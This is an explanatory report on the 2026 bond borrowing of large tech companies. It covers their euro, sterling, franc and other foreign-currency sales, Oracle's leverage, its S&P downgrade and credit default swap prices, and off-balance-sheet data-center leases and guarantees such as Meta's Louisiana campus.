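Meta doesn't seem to have got a lower spread in euros than in dollars when it sold bonds in both currencies in November. Its 30-year dollar bonds yielded 7.36%, 2.2 percentage points more than Treasuries, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese newspaper. Two days before Meta's euro sale, Alphabet sold 19-year euro bonds at 5.29%, 1.7 points above German government bonds, which implies a German yield of about 3.6%. Meta's euro bonds due in 2044 pay 6.05%, almost 2.5 points above that. The comparison is rough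 because the maturities don't match exactly. Meta's euro coupons were lower because German government yields were lower than Treasury yields.

Servidea says foreign borrowing was cheaper than dollars in some cases and at least similar in others, which is a more careful description than Morningstar's. Paying a little more abroad can also make sense. In March, Amazon borrowed $37 billion in dollars and the equivalent of $16.8 billion in euros. Suppose that borrowing it all in dollars would have added 5 basis points to the rate on the whole $53.8 billion, or about $27 million a year. Amazon could then have paid up to 16 basis points more on the euro part than on the dollar part and still spent less on interest overall.

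Companies that keep the euros, as Baratta described, get the low coupon without paying for a swap. They are making a small bet that the euro won't rise by more than they save. The bet is not very risky for a company with plenty of European income, although the company can't convert the euros it spends on interest into dollars.

### The sales of 2026

Alphabet borrowed €13.25 billion in two sales in 2025. The sales below total much more and are in six currencies. The last column gives the cover ratio where available.

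| Month in 2026 | Company | Amount | Years to maturity | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alphabet | £5.5 billion | 3 to 100 | about 5 |
| February | Alphabet | CHF 3.055 billion | 3 to 25 | |
| March | Amazon | €14.5 billion | | about 2 |
| May | Alphabet | €9 billion | 4 to 37 | |
| May | Alphabet | C$8.5 billion | 5 to 30 | |
| May | Alphabet | ¥576.5 billion | | |
| May | Amazon | CHF 2.82 billion | 3 to 25 | |
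| June | Amazon | C$14 billion | 3 and longer | |
| August | Alphabet | A$5.5 billion | 3 to 20 | |
| September | Amazon | £4.25 billion | 3 to 19 | 2.5 |
| November | Alphabet | €6 billion | 2 to 19 | 2.9 |
| November | Meta | €9 billion | 4 to 38 | 5.9 |
| November | Alphabet | C$6 billion | | |

Amazon's March euro bond sale is still the largest by any company. Together with the dollar part, it beat the previous record for a corporate bond sale in any currency, the $49 billion that Verizon raised in 2013. A banker on the deal told IFR that Amazon priced the euro bonds a day after the dollar ones because the lead banks wanted the dollar sale to set the tone in a nervous market. Investors ordered the equivalent of $158 billion of bonds across both currencies. Subtracting the dollar orders leaves $32 billion to $39 billion for the euro bonds, or about twice what Amazon sold. GlobalCapital's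 *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) described demand as strong for all eight parts, but noted that Amazon paid somewhat more than Alphabet.

In May, Alphabet borrowed in three currencies, including €9 billion and C$8.5 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) lists coupons from 3.2% to 4.8% on the euro bonds and from 3.65% to 5% on the Canadian ones. The Canadian sale was then the largest by any company in the country's history, according to Canadian Lawyer. Amazon broke that record about a month later with a C$14 billion sale, worth about US$10 billion. Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026) reported the sale from the company's SEC filing.

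Amazon's franc sale came between the two. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* reported that Amazon increased the amount several times as orders arrived. Schellenberg Wittmer (2026), the banks' Swiss law firm, confirmed a final amount of CHF 2.82 billion.

Alphabet added Australian dollars in August, with fixed coupons of 5.2% to 6.9% (Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026)).

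By September, European investors were becoming more selective. Orders for Amazon's sterling bonds fell from about £12 billion to £10.65 billion when its banks cut the yield, according to Bahceli in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. The drop was much smaller than in Amazon's July dollar sale. But in February, Alphabet had drawn orders for five times the amount it offered, and Gordon Shannon, a partner at TwentyFour Asset Management, said Amazon's result showed that "demand is not unlimited".

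Alphabet and Meta sold the €15 billion of bonds in early November. Alphabet went first, on November 2, and Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, put demand at more than €17 billion. Alphabet's new 19-year bonds yielded 5.29%, compared with a 4.5% coupon on the 19-year euro bonds it sold in May. European government bond yields had also risen, so the difference of 0.79 percentage points can't all be attributed to greater worry about Alphabet.

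Meta's first euro sale followed on November 4 and attracted €53 billion of orders, a record for a corporate bond in Europe. Its SEC filing lists six parts with coupons from 4.3% to 6.4%, the last due in 2065, according to Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026). The price explains much of the demand. Meta offered a clearly higher premium than its rivals had, according to the Chinese financial news report *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (东方财富网, 2026). Ehsan calculated that Meta paid 1.4 times what Alphabet did. That must refer to the spread over German government bonds, which is about 1.4 times as large for Meta's 2044 bonds as for Alphabet's 19-year bonds, while the yield is only about 1.14 times as high.

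Alphabet sold C$6 billion of bonds on November 19. The sale had four parts and brought in about C$5.97 billion after bank fees, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

### The 100-year bond

Alphabet's sterling sale in February included £1 billion of bonds due in 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since 1997, according to a Reuters story on Euronext's website.

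Lending to a technology company for a century sounds reckless, since few companies of any kind last that long. But the final repayment hardly matters to the price. At a yield of 6.125%, a promise of £1,000 in 100 years is worth

£1,000 ÷ 1.06125¹⁰⁰ = £2.62

Nearly all the bond's value comes from its interest payments, mostly those made in the first few decades. The buyer needs Alphabet to stay financially healthy for a long time, but not all the way to 2126.

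The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* points out that British pension schemes and insurers are the natural buyers of long sterling bonds. A pension scheme can use a very long bond to balance the pensions it will owe, because both lose value when interest rates rise.

An investor who might have to sell runs a bigger risk. In September, Amazon's 19-year sterling bonds yielded about 6.7%. If investors wanted the same yield from Alphabet's 100-year bond, it would trade at about £914 per £1,000, a loss of almost 9% in seven months.

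### Morgan Stanley's €50 billion and the comparison with France

Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers would borrow about €50 billion in euros in 2026. The Next Web wrote that this would make American Big Tech the largest source of corporate debt in the eurozone, ahead of France.

In Bahceli's June report, the €50 billion forecast covers the hyperscalers, but the comparison with France is between all American companies and French companies, not the French government. The hyperscalers' borrowing could help American companies as a group overtake French ones.

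In August 2025, American companies made up nearly 19% of a large fund that tracks euro corporate bonds, second only to French companies, according to The Star's *Analysis-From Alphabet to Visa, US giants drive euro-denominated bond surge* (2025). A year later, by Duquerroy and colleagues' count, the five hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, slightly over 1% of the main indexes. November's €15 billion might have raised that share to about 1.5%. The hyperscalers alone would have to borrow more than ten times as much in euros as they have so far to match French companies.

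The United States was already close to France before most of these sales. Pfizer, Visa and other American companies have sold euro bonds for years, and non-financial American companies had sold a record of more than €60 billion in 2026 by the start of June. The American share of Morningstar's euro index is 20.12%, up only about half a percentage point from 19.58% at the start of the year, and the hyperscalers contributed to that increase. It isn't clear whether the United States has passed France since then.

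The €50 billion now looks a little too high:

€14.5 billion + €9 billion + €6 billion + €9 billion = €38.5 billion

Reaching the forecast would require another €11.5 billion in December. According to 金融界's *Alphabet申请发行最多60亿欧元票据，Meta考虑发债至少200亿美元* (2026), Alphabet's two sales, totaling €15 billion, would break Amazon's €14.5 billion record for the most a company has borrowed in euro bonds in a calendar year.

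Borrowing in all foreign currencies is much larger, at about $93 billion in 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined. Alphabet raised about $47 billion of this, made up of $35.8 billion through September, plus $6.7 billion in euros and $4.2 billion in Canadian dollars in November. The euro figure uses the dollar conversion in Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). Amazon raised $36 billion in four sales, and Meta raised $10 billion in one.

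More than two-thirds of that was in European currencies. Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* counted $48 billion in euros, pounds and francs before the November sales, more than three times the total for 2025. With those sales, the 2026 total is about $65 billion.

### Whether European borrowers pay more

The Next Web also argued that a startup in Munich or Paris could pay more to borrow "simply because Amazon got there first". Startups don't usually sell investment-grade bonds, so the argument is more plausible for a European utility or telephone company that sells long-term bonds to the same insurers that buy Amazon's.

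Duquerroy and colleagues think the same pressures as in the dollar market could cause it: heavy supply, investors' limited room to buy more, and the hyperscalers' growing weight in bond indexes.

They then looked for these effects in data up to August 20 and found little sign of them. Spreads on the hyperscalers' euro bonds had risen, but those on other companies' bonds had stayed stable. Orders for European companies' new bonds had stayed strong all year, while orders for the hyperscalers' bonds had begun to slip. If the hyperscalers were taking money from other borrowers, European companies should have had more trouble finding buyers.

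GlobalCapital's *Amazon's €14.5bn money magnet redefines what is possible in credit* (2026) reported that investors were more than willing to buy other companies' bonds alongside Amazon's in March. However, some European companies apparently avoided selling on the same days as a hyperscaler, according to Duquerroy and colleagues. Moving a sale by a few days costs little in a calm market, but it could cost more in a bad one.

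The ECB evidence ends before November, when the hyperscalers sold €15 billion of euro bonds in three days. Their share was growing quickly, and they accounted for 15% of the increase in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026. Spreads were stable, but European companies might have paid even less without the new competition.

Some evidence of pressure appeared in November, when 金融界 reported that some European companies had responded to the hyperscalers' bond sales by choosing shorter maturities. Average spreads would not show the cost of that choice, because a company that sells a five-year bond instead of a 15-year one may pay no more interest today but has to borrow again sooner, at whatever rate investors then want.

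Viktor Hjort, head of global credit strategy at BNP Paribas, called the situation a bond glut, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). He thinks the hyperscalers' presence in the euro market is now large enough to make companies compete for money with each other and with governments.

The case that governments already pay more because of AI is weaker. Martin (2026), in *How AI giants could raise the cost of borrowing in Europe*, describes tech companies competing with France, Germany and Italy for money. France's ten-year yield rose from about 3.7% to nearly 5% in the six months to early November, but the hyperscalers sold euro bonds in March, May and November, so most of the increase happened while they were selling none. France also has public debt of 119% of its yearly economic output and a deficit above 5%, which are good reasons for lenders to want more interest regardless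 of how much tech companies borrow. The French government pays €79 billion a year in interest, about twice what the hyperscalers borrowed in euros in 2026.

AI borrowing could still affect European governments indirectly by raising US Treasury yields, which investors compare with European yields. Duquerroy and colleagues had seen no such effect in the euro area by August.

Yicai also cites two findings that are weak evidence that AI bonds raise other borrowers' costs. Goldman Sachs found that interest costs at large European companies had risen by half as a share of sales since 2022. Alphabet didn't sell its first euro bond until 2025, so most of that increase probably comes from central banks raising rates. A January study from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that cities and regions in Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Canada tended to pay more to borrow where AI use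 was spreading fastest. But the study measured the adoption of AI, not competition from AI bonds, and it came out before the large foreign bond sales of 2026.

So far, the hyperscalers have mostly raised their own borrowing costs in Europe. Any effect on other borrowers is more likely to appear first in smaller markets. Alphabet and Amazon already account for about 3.5% of the Swiss corporate bond index, roughly three times their share of the euro index, and Alphabet became the fourth-largest borrower in a sterling corporate index after a single bond sale. The euro market will probably face a harder test in 2027, when the Dutch bank ING expects the hyperscalers to sell about €60 billion of euro bonds, over 50% more than they have sold in 2026.

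## Interest costs, credit ratings and Oracle's downgrade

The five companies together paid a little over $10 billion in interest in 2025, more than double what they paid in 2019, according to Business Report. Alphabet's free cash flow alone, $64 billion in the year to March 2026, could have covered that several times over. (The Next Web reports the $64 billion as a quarterly figure, but it must be yearly, since Alphabet's free cash flow in the March quarter was only about $10 billion.) By September, Alphabet's twelve-month free cash flow had fallen to $19.7 billion, still nearly twice the group's 2025 interest bill.

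Alphabet, Amazon and Meta added about $140 billion of bonds and loans in the first half of 2026. At an average rate of 5%, that debt would add $7 billion a year to the group's 2025 interest bill, raising it to about $17 billion, excluding debt sold since June. That is still only about 2% of the operating cash flow that Goldman Sachs expected from the five companies in 2026.

Oracle's interest costs were $3.6 billion in the year to May 2025, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. That is about a third of the five companies' total, even though Oracle has by far the smallest business.

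### Leverage and interest coverage

Lenders use two ratios to judge whether a company can carry its debt:

Leverage = debt ÷ yearly EBITDA

Interest coverage = yearly EBITDA ÷ yearly interest

EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the gradual write-off of assets such as patents). It roughly measures what the business earns before it pays lenders and the government. Some analysts calculate interest coverage from operating profit instead, which gives a lower ratio.

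Ranganathan put Oracle's leverage at about 4.3 and each of the other four companies' at under 1. A ratio above 4 usually signals financial strain. For Alphabet and Amazon, the table uses operating cash flow instead of EBITDA, which probably overstates their leverage slightly because operating cash flow is calculated after interest and tax.

| Company | Debt in mid-2026 | Yearly earnings or cash flow | Leverage |
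|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $100.2 billion | $170 billion (first half, doubled) | 0.6 |
| Amazon | $128.9 billion | $168 billion (year to September) | 0.8 |
| Meta | $83.7 billion | | under 1 |
| Microsoft | $40.3 billion | | under 1 |
| Oracle | $129.5 billion | about $30 billion | 4.3 |

Leases would raise these ratios. Amazon's would be about 1.3 with the $94.3 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet.

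The gap in interest coverage is just as wide. The four companies other than Oracle paid roughly $7 billion in interest in 2025. Amazon's operating cash flow alone was $139.5 billion that year, about 20 times that amount.

Oracle's $30 billion of EBITDA is about eight times the interest it paid in the year to May 2025. Since then, it has sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, $25 billion in February 2026 and $10 billion in November. If the first two sales cost an average of 5.5%, Oracle's yearly interest is now around $6.7 billion, ignoring repayments, and its EBITDA is about 4.5 times that. Oracle can pay its interest, but a bad year would hurt it much more than it would hurt Amazon.

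EBITDA makes all five companies look financially stronger than they are because it leaves out depreciation. A software company can ignore depreciation for a while without much harm, but a company that rents out AI chips has to replace them every few years, so some of its EBITDA isn't available to lenders.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, considers the group's debt manageable. "If they were borrowing an order of magnitude more? That would look bad," he said, according to The Next Web. His view fits the ratios of four of the five companies. Even ten times the 2025 interest bill would be about 13% of the group's expected operating cash flow, although the companies would have to build less to pay it. Jason Pompeii of Fitch was more skeptical and called the demand for AI "very aspirational at this point". His concern is future revenue, which low leverage today doesn't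 guarantee.

### Replacing cheap old debt

A company's interest bill can rise even if its debt doesn't, because it usually repays old bonds by selling new ones at current rates. In March 2020, Oracle sold $3.5 billion of five-year notes with a 2.5% coupon, according to Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2020). In November 2026, it paid 7.45% on notes due in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). On $3.5 billion, the difference is large:

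$3.5 billion × 2.5% = $88 million a year

$3.5 billion × 7.45% = $261 million a year

Most of the increase in Oracle's rate came from higher Treasury yields. The five-year Treasury yielded only 0.41% in March 2020, when the pandemic had driven interest rates close to zero. Oracle paid 2.1 percentage points more than that, a spread that was already high because investors were panicking. In November 2026, the five-year Treasury yield was probably between 4% and 5.2%, which would account for 3.6 to 4.8 points of the 4.95-point rise.

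Oracle has about $10 billion of debt due in its 2028 fiscal year, which runs from June 2027 to May 2028. Fitch expects Oracle to refinance it, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If the old debt has an average interest rate of 3% and Oracle replaces it at 7.45%, its annual interest bill will rise by about $445 million even though it owes the same amount.

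Refinancing matters less for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Most of their debt is new, so they have few low-interest bonds to replace, and their interest costs are rising mainly because they owe more.

### The bonds of late October and early November

Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta sold a combined $50 billion of dollar bonds, while Alphabet sold only euro bonds.

| Date | Company | Amount | Reported terms |
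|---|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Microsoft | $25 billion | 45 basis points over Treasuries at 5 years, 95 at 30 years |
| November 2 | Oracle | $10 billion | Coupons from 7% (due 2029) to 8.65% (due 2046) |
| November 2 | Alphabet | €6 billion | 5.29% yield at 19 years |
| November 3 | Meta | $15 billion | Coupons of 5.85% (due 2031) and 6.25% (due 2033); 220 basis points over Treasuries at 30 years |
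| November 4 | Meta | €9 billion | Coupons from 4.3% to 6.4% |

Meta's two dollar coupons come from its SEC filing, as reported in 东方财富网's *Meta将通过五期美元债券发行募资150亿美元* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' figures, the five parts of Oracle's borrowing add $777 million a year to its interest costs, at an average rate of almost 7.8%. Microsoft borrowed two and a half times as much, but its yearly interest on that debt is probably less than twice Oracle's.

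Treasury yields explain why all three companies paid more than they would have a few years ago, while their spreads explain why Oracle paid so much more than Microsoft. Reports put the yield on Meta's 30-year bonds at between 7.36%, the Global Times figure, and 7.5%, the top of the range in DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026). Subtracting the spread of 2.2 percentage points leaves a Treasury yield of 5.2% to 5.3%. Applying that to the other two companies gives a rough breakdown:

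| Bond | Treasury yield | Company's spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 30 years | 5.2–5.3% | 0.95 points | about 6.2% |
| Meta, 30 years | 5.2–5.3% | 2.2 points | about 7.4% |
| Oracle, 20 years | 5.2–5.3% | about 3.4 points | 8.65% |

(This assumes that 20-year and 30-year Treasury yields were similar and didn't move much between the sales.)

Oracle's banks first offered its longest bonds at about 3.6 percentage points over Treasuries, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). Demand seems to have been good enough for them to cut the spread a little.

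Comparing bonds with the same maturity avoids estimating the Treasury yield. Oracle paid 1.6 percentage points more than Meta on both the notes due in 2031 and those due in 2033. The two companies sold the notes a day apart, so nearly all of that gap reflects what investors think of Oracle.

Meta's borrowing costs had also risen sharply, with the spread on its 30-year bonds nearly 0.9 points higher than in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Meta had to pay much more to attract about the same demand relative to the size of the sale. Orders peaked at $58 billion, or 3.9 times the amount sold, compared with $96 billion for $25 billion of bonds in April, or 3.8 times.

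### How rating agencies judge these companies

Rating agencies consider both the business and its finances. Moody's has based Oracle's rating partly on its strong position in business software, its size and its many customers, which make future income more predictable. The agencies then forecast leverage and free cash flow for several years ahead. They also judge whether managers are willing to protect the rating, for example by having the company issue new shares when debt gets too high.

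Each rating also has an outlook, which is negative when the agency thinks a cut is possible and stable when it doesn't currently expect a change.

Microsoft has the top AAA rating, Alphabet is in the AA range and Fitch rates Amazon AA-. S&P kept Meta at AA- in the fall but changed its outlook from stable to negative because AI spending could weaken its cash flow, according to the Korean news report *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). Meta is also seeking to raise up to $97.5 billion more, partly by selling shares. A one-step cut would put Meta at A+, still well above junk.

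The agencies disagree slightly about Oracle:

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Steps above junk | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | stable | 1 | Cut from BBB on July 9, 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | negative | 2 | Kept on November 2, 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | stable | 2 | Kept on November 2, 2026 |

### Why S&P cut Oracle's rating

S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on capex in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027. In June, Oracle raised its plan to between $90 billion and $95 billion, mostly because of more expensive components and new contracts. "We underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business," S&P wrote, according to PPC Land.

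Oracle can't fund spending on that scale from its own business. Its capex of $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 already equaled 83% of its revenue. Customers are expected to repay up to $25 billion of the current year's spending, but S&P still forecast a free cash flow shortfall of nearly $42 billion, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion.

S&P's second concern was OpenAI, which accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on data centers it had leased largely to serve OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare computing capacity for their own products, but Oracle relies much more on outside customers.

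Competition could make that problem worse. SpaceX has started renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta may do something similar. S&P thinks demand is strong today, but Oracle might have to accept lower prices when its contracts come up for renewal. S&P also described the profitability of individual AI infrastructure projects as opaque, so lenders can't easily check whether Oracle is charging enough.

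S&P gave Oracle a stable outlook partly because the company was requiring some customers to pay in advance and raising money from shareholders. Oracle had sold $5 billion of convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend and later turns into ordinary shares, and it planned to sell $20 billion of ordinary shares. S&P expects the cash shortfall to peak in the current fiscal year and free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029.

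S&P could cut the rating again if Oracle seems likely to miss that date or if its leverage stays above 4.5. (金融界 gives the limit as 4, but that was the threshold for the old BBB rating.) Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst who covers Oracle, estimated leverage of 3.6 in May and expected it to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years, according to Ranganathan. Earnings just over 2% below S&P's forecast would raise that peak to 4.5, though a brief rise above the limit wouldn't necessarily lead to a cut.

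### Whether the rating is too generous

Chang's leverage estimate of 3.6 is lower than the 4.3 calculated from Oracle's reported figures, probably because S&P subtracts cash from debt. Moody's put Oracle's adjusted leverage above 4 in November. Oracle can therefore appear to be within S&P's limit or close to breaching it, depending on which adjustments are used.

Future leases make an even bigger difference. According to PPC Land, S&P added $260 billion of lease commitments to Oracle's debt. S&P can't have included the whole amount in its leverage ratio, because that would bring the debt to $390 billion, about 13 times EBITDA. It probably counts the leases as they start, when the data centers should also begin to earn money.

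Critics think S&P has been too lenient with Oracle. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepts that agencies can give companies time to prove their business models but argues that the figures still have to make sense. In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) calculates Oracle's leverage at 9.3, argues that its rating is six steps too high, and criticizes S&P for loosening the leverage threshold for a downgrade.

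Fitch's rating of Oracle gives the critics some support. In February, Fitch said it could take negative rating action if Oracle's leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included. Oracle's reported leverage was well above 3.5 by May, but Fitch kept the rating and its stable outlook in November. Fitch presumably expects the ratio to fall as new data centers open, a forecast that will look very optimistic if they open late.

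Dubitsky's conclusion seems too pessimistic for now. Oracle raised $20 billion from bonds and shares in a single day in November, which it couldn't have done if investors expected it to default soon. But investors don't treat Oracle as an ordinary BBB borrower either.

### What credit default swaps cost

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee for protection against a default. At a price of 300 basis points, protecting $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $300,000 a year.

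| Date in 2026 | Five-year swap on Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 150 basis points | about 30 a year earlier |
| Early August | 215 | other hyperscalers around 80 |
| October, record high | about 320 | |
| Late October | about 275 | Meta 116 |
| November 12 | about 300 | |

A swap price gives a rough estimate of how likely default is. Suppose bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption. The yearly fee should then be about 60% of the yearly chance of default:

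3% ÷ 60% = 5% a year

Over five years, that comes to a 23% chance of default. The same calculation at 80 basis points gives between 6% and 7%.

These estimates are almost certainly too high. Sellers of protection want a profit for taking the risk, so they charge more than their expected losses. Banks and investors who want protection against a general AI slump also push up the price, because Oracle is an obvious company to buy it on. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the percentages, and it shows that traders consider Oracle much riskier than its peers. 金融界 notes that a price of 320 basis points is typical of companies rated BB or B, which are junk grades.

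The price also rose far more after S&P's July cut than a one-step downgrade would suggest. S&P didn't change the rating again, so traders were probably reacting to Oracle's growing spending plans and to worries about AI debt in general.

### Oracle's response

Oracle declined to comment for Ranganathan's August article, but it has told investors it will spend carefully and protect its investment-grade rating. It points to its signed contracts, whose value had grown to about $664 billion by the fall. David Brown, a senior portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, which owns Oracle bonds, thinks the company is committed to keeping the rating.

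Oracle has a mixed record on its earlier assurances. In February, it said it would raise about $25 billion from shareholders as well as borrowing, and it did raise the money from shareholders. Its bonds had been trading like junk bonds for weeks, but the announcement brought record demand for a $25 billion bond sale, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). In June, Oracle said it didn't plan to issue any more debt in calendar 2026, but less than five months later it sold another $10 billion of bonds.

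The November sales were part of a new plan. On October 28, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new financing from investors through fiscal 2030, half from debt and half from shares, not counting refinancing. It also set a target of more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. Its share price rose about 11% the next day. The following Monday, Oracle raised nearly all of the $20 billion, selling the new shares at $116, 11.2% below Friday's closing price.

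Moody's and Fitch kept their ratings unchanged that day. Fitch thought Oracle's $37 billion of cash and securities, together with the new $20 billion, would cover its near-term spending. Moody's kept its negative outlook because of the cost of the buildout, uncertain financing and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's thinks the whole AI project, including chips and leased sites, could cost more than $500 billion, and it put Oracle's free cash flow at −$35 billion for the year to August.

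Oracle's plan leaves little room for delay. The cash and new financing come to about $57 billion. 金融界 reports that analysts expect free cash flow of about −$24 billion this fiscal year and −$36 billion next year, a total shortfall of about $60 billion. Fitch's cash figure already reflects some of this year's shortfall, but Oracle also pays dividends, which cost $4.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Oracle would then have to improve its free cash flow by about $66 billion in a single year to meet its 2029 target. Fitch thinks this is achievable because it expects Oracle's capex to drop sharply and its revenue to exceed $180 billion in 2029, nearly three times the fiscal 2026 level.

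The $20 billion limit is also less strict than it sounds. Oracle expects suppliers to let it pay later for some equipment, and customers to provide hardware or pay in advance. Oracle still owes the delayed payments to suppliers, even though they don't count toward the limit.

### What a fall to junk would do

Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel. If Oracle became one, funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell its bonds, some immediately and others within a few months. Junk-bond funds could buy them, but they have less money and would probably want a lower price. Oracle owes so much that the sales could be unusually large. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* ranked it second among non-financial debt issuers in July, and Dubitsky thinks it could become the largest fallen angel in history.

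One more cut by S&P wouldn't necessarily force all these funds to sell. Many bond indexes use the middle of the three agencies' ratings. If S&P lowered Oracle to BB+ while Moody's and Fitch kept their ratings, the middle rating would still be two steps above junk. It would fall to junk only if Moody's or Fitch also lowered its rating by two steps. But some funds have stricter rules of their own, and many managers would sell before they had to.

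On July 31, Morgan Stanley credit analyst Lindsay Tyler said there was a risk that Oracle would have two ratings at the lowest investment grade by the end of the year. She described a fall to junk as a medium-term risk. The decisions by Moody's and Fitch in November make it less likely that Oracle will have two ratings at the lowest investment grade by then.

Forced selling would lower the price of Oracle's bonds. If the yield on its new 20-year bonds rose by one percentage point, a $1,000 bond would fall to about $913. The drop might be smaller than investors fear, because Oracle's bonds already pay yields typical of junk bonds and many cautious funds have probably sold some of their holdings. However, nobody knows how much of the risk the price already reflects.

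Oracle would face the main cost when it borrowed again. Refinancing the roughly $10 billion due in fiscal 2028 at a rate one percentage point higher would cost an extra $100 million a year, which Oracle could afford. Losing access to some lenders could be more damaging, especially before the new data centers earned enough to pay for themselves.

Oracle's rating also affects financing beyond its own bonds. According to Ranganathan, the terms of $14 billion of debt for a data center campus in Michigan depend on it, and so does the interest rate on a separate $10 billion credit line. Oracle has warned that a lower rating could make short-term borrowing harder and worsen the terms of its data center leases. A downgrade could raise Oracle's costs just as it needed more cash, which would make another downgrade more likely.

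## Leases, guarantees and other commitments outside reported debt

When S&P cut Oracle's rating in July, it counted $260 billion of lease commitments as well as the company's bonds. Most of those leases seem to have been for unfinished data centers, so they weren't yet on Oracle's balance sheet. Binding future payments that a company hasn't yet recorded as debt are called off-balance-sheet commitments. All five hyperscalers have them, and the total is at least three times what the companies owe on bonds and loans.

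### When a commitment reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's books when the landlord makes the property available, not when the tenant signs. The tenant then records a liability equal to the present value of the agreed rent, and an asset of about the same size for the right to use the building. Until then, a large lease appears only in the explanatory notes that follow the main tables.

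Suppose a company signs a lease in 2026 on a data center that will open in 2028. It will pay $1 billion a year for 15 years. In 2026 and 2027, its notes disclose $15 billion of future rent, and its balance sheet shows nothing. When the site opens, the company records a liability. At an interest rate of 5%, that is

$1 billion × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁵) = $10.4 billion

The two figures describe the same lease. The one in the notes is almost 50% higher because it is the total undiscounted rent, so comparing it directly with a company's debt overstates the lease's relative size.

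Waiting to record the lease as a liability is sensible because the tenant normally owes no rent if the landlord never finishes the building. But the tenant can't back out just because its plans change, so it was as committed in 2027 as in 2028.

The liability also depends on the length of the lease, which includes the years the tenant has committed to and any renewals it is reasonably certain to exercise. A short lease with many optional renewals can therefore produce a much smaller liability than a long lease on the same building.

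Orders for chips work in a similar way. If a company agrees to buy $10 billion of servers next year, it owes nothing for them today and records the bill when they arrive. Some purchase contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the buyer must pay for a minimum amount, of electricity for example, even if it doesn't use it all.

Guarantees are harder to account for because the company may never have to pay. A tenant that guarantees the future value of a building it rents records only what it will probably owe. If there is a 30% chance that it will have to pay $10 billion, the expected payment is $3 billion, but the tenant records nothing because payment isn't probable. The rules for other guarantees differ in detail, but the recorded liability is usually far below the maximum payment.

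### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines a lease with a guarantee. Its owner is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. In the usual arrangement, as the BIS describes it, outside investors put in some of the money and the vehicle borrows the rest privately. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long-term contract to use the site, and its payments cover the vehicle's debt.

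Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the vehicle and Meta owns 20%. Most of the project's $27 billion came from bond investors who lent to the vehicle, so TechSpot's description of it as a $27 billion investment from Blue Owl is a little misleading.

Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus. The initial leases run for four years and Meta can extend them, so it can leave long before the vehicle has repaid its lenders. Because few investors would lend $27 billion against four years' rent, Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up the difference, up to a limit.

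Meta's guarantee is limited to $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). This is slightly more than the vehicle borrowed, so the lenders rely on Meta for almost all their protection. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable, according to its filing, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026).

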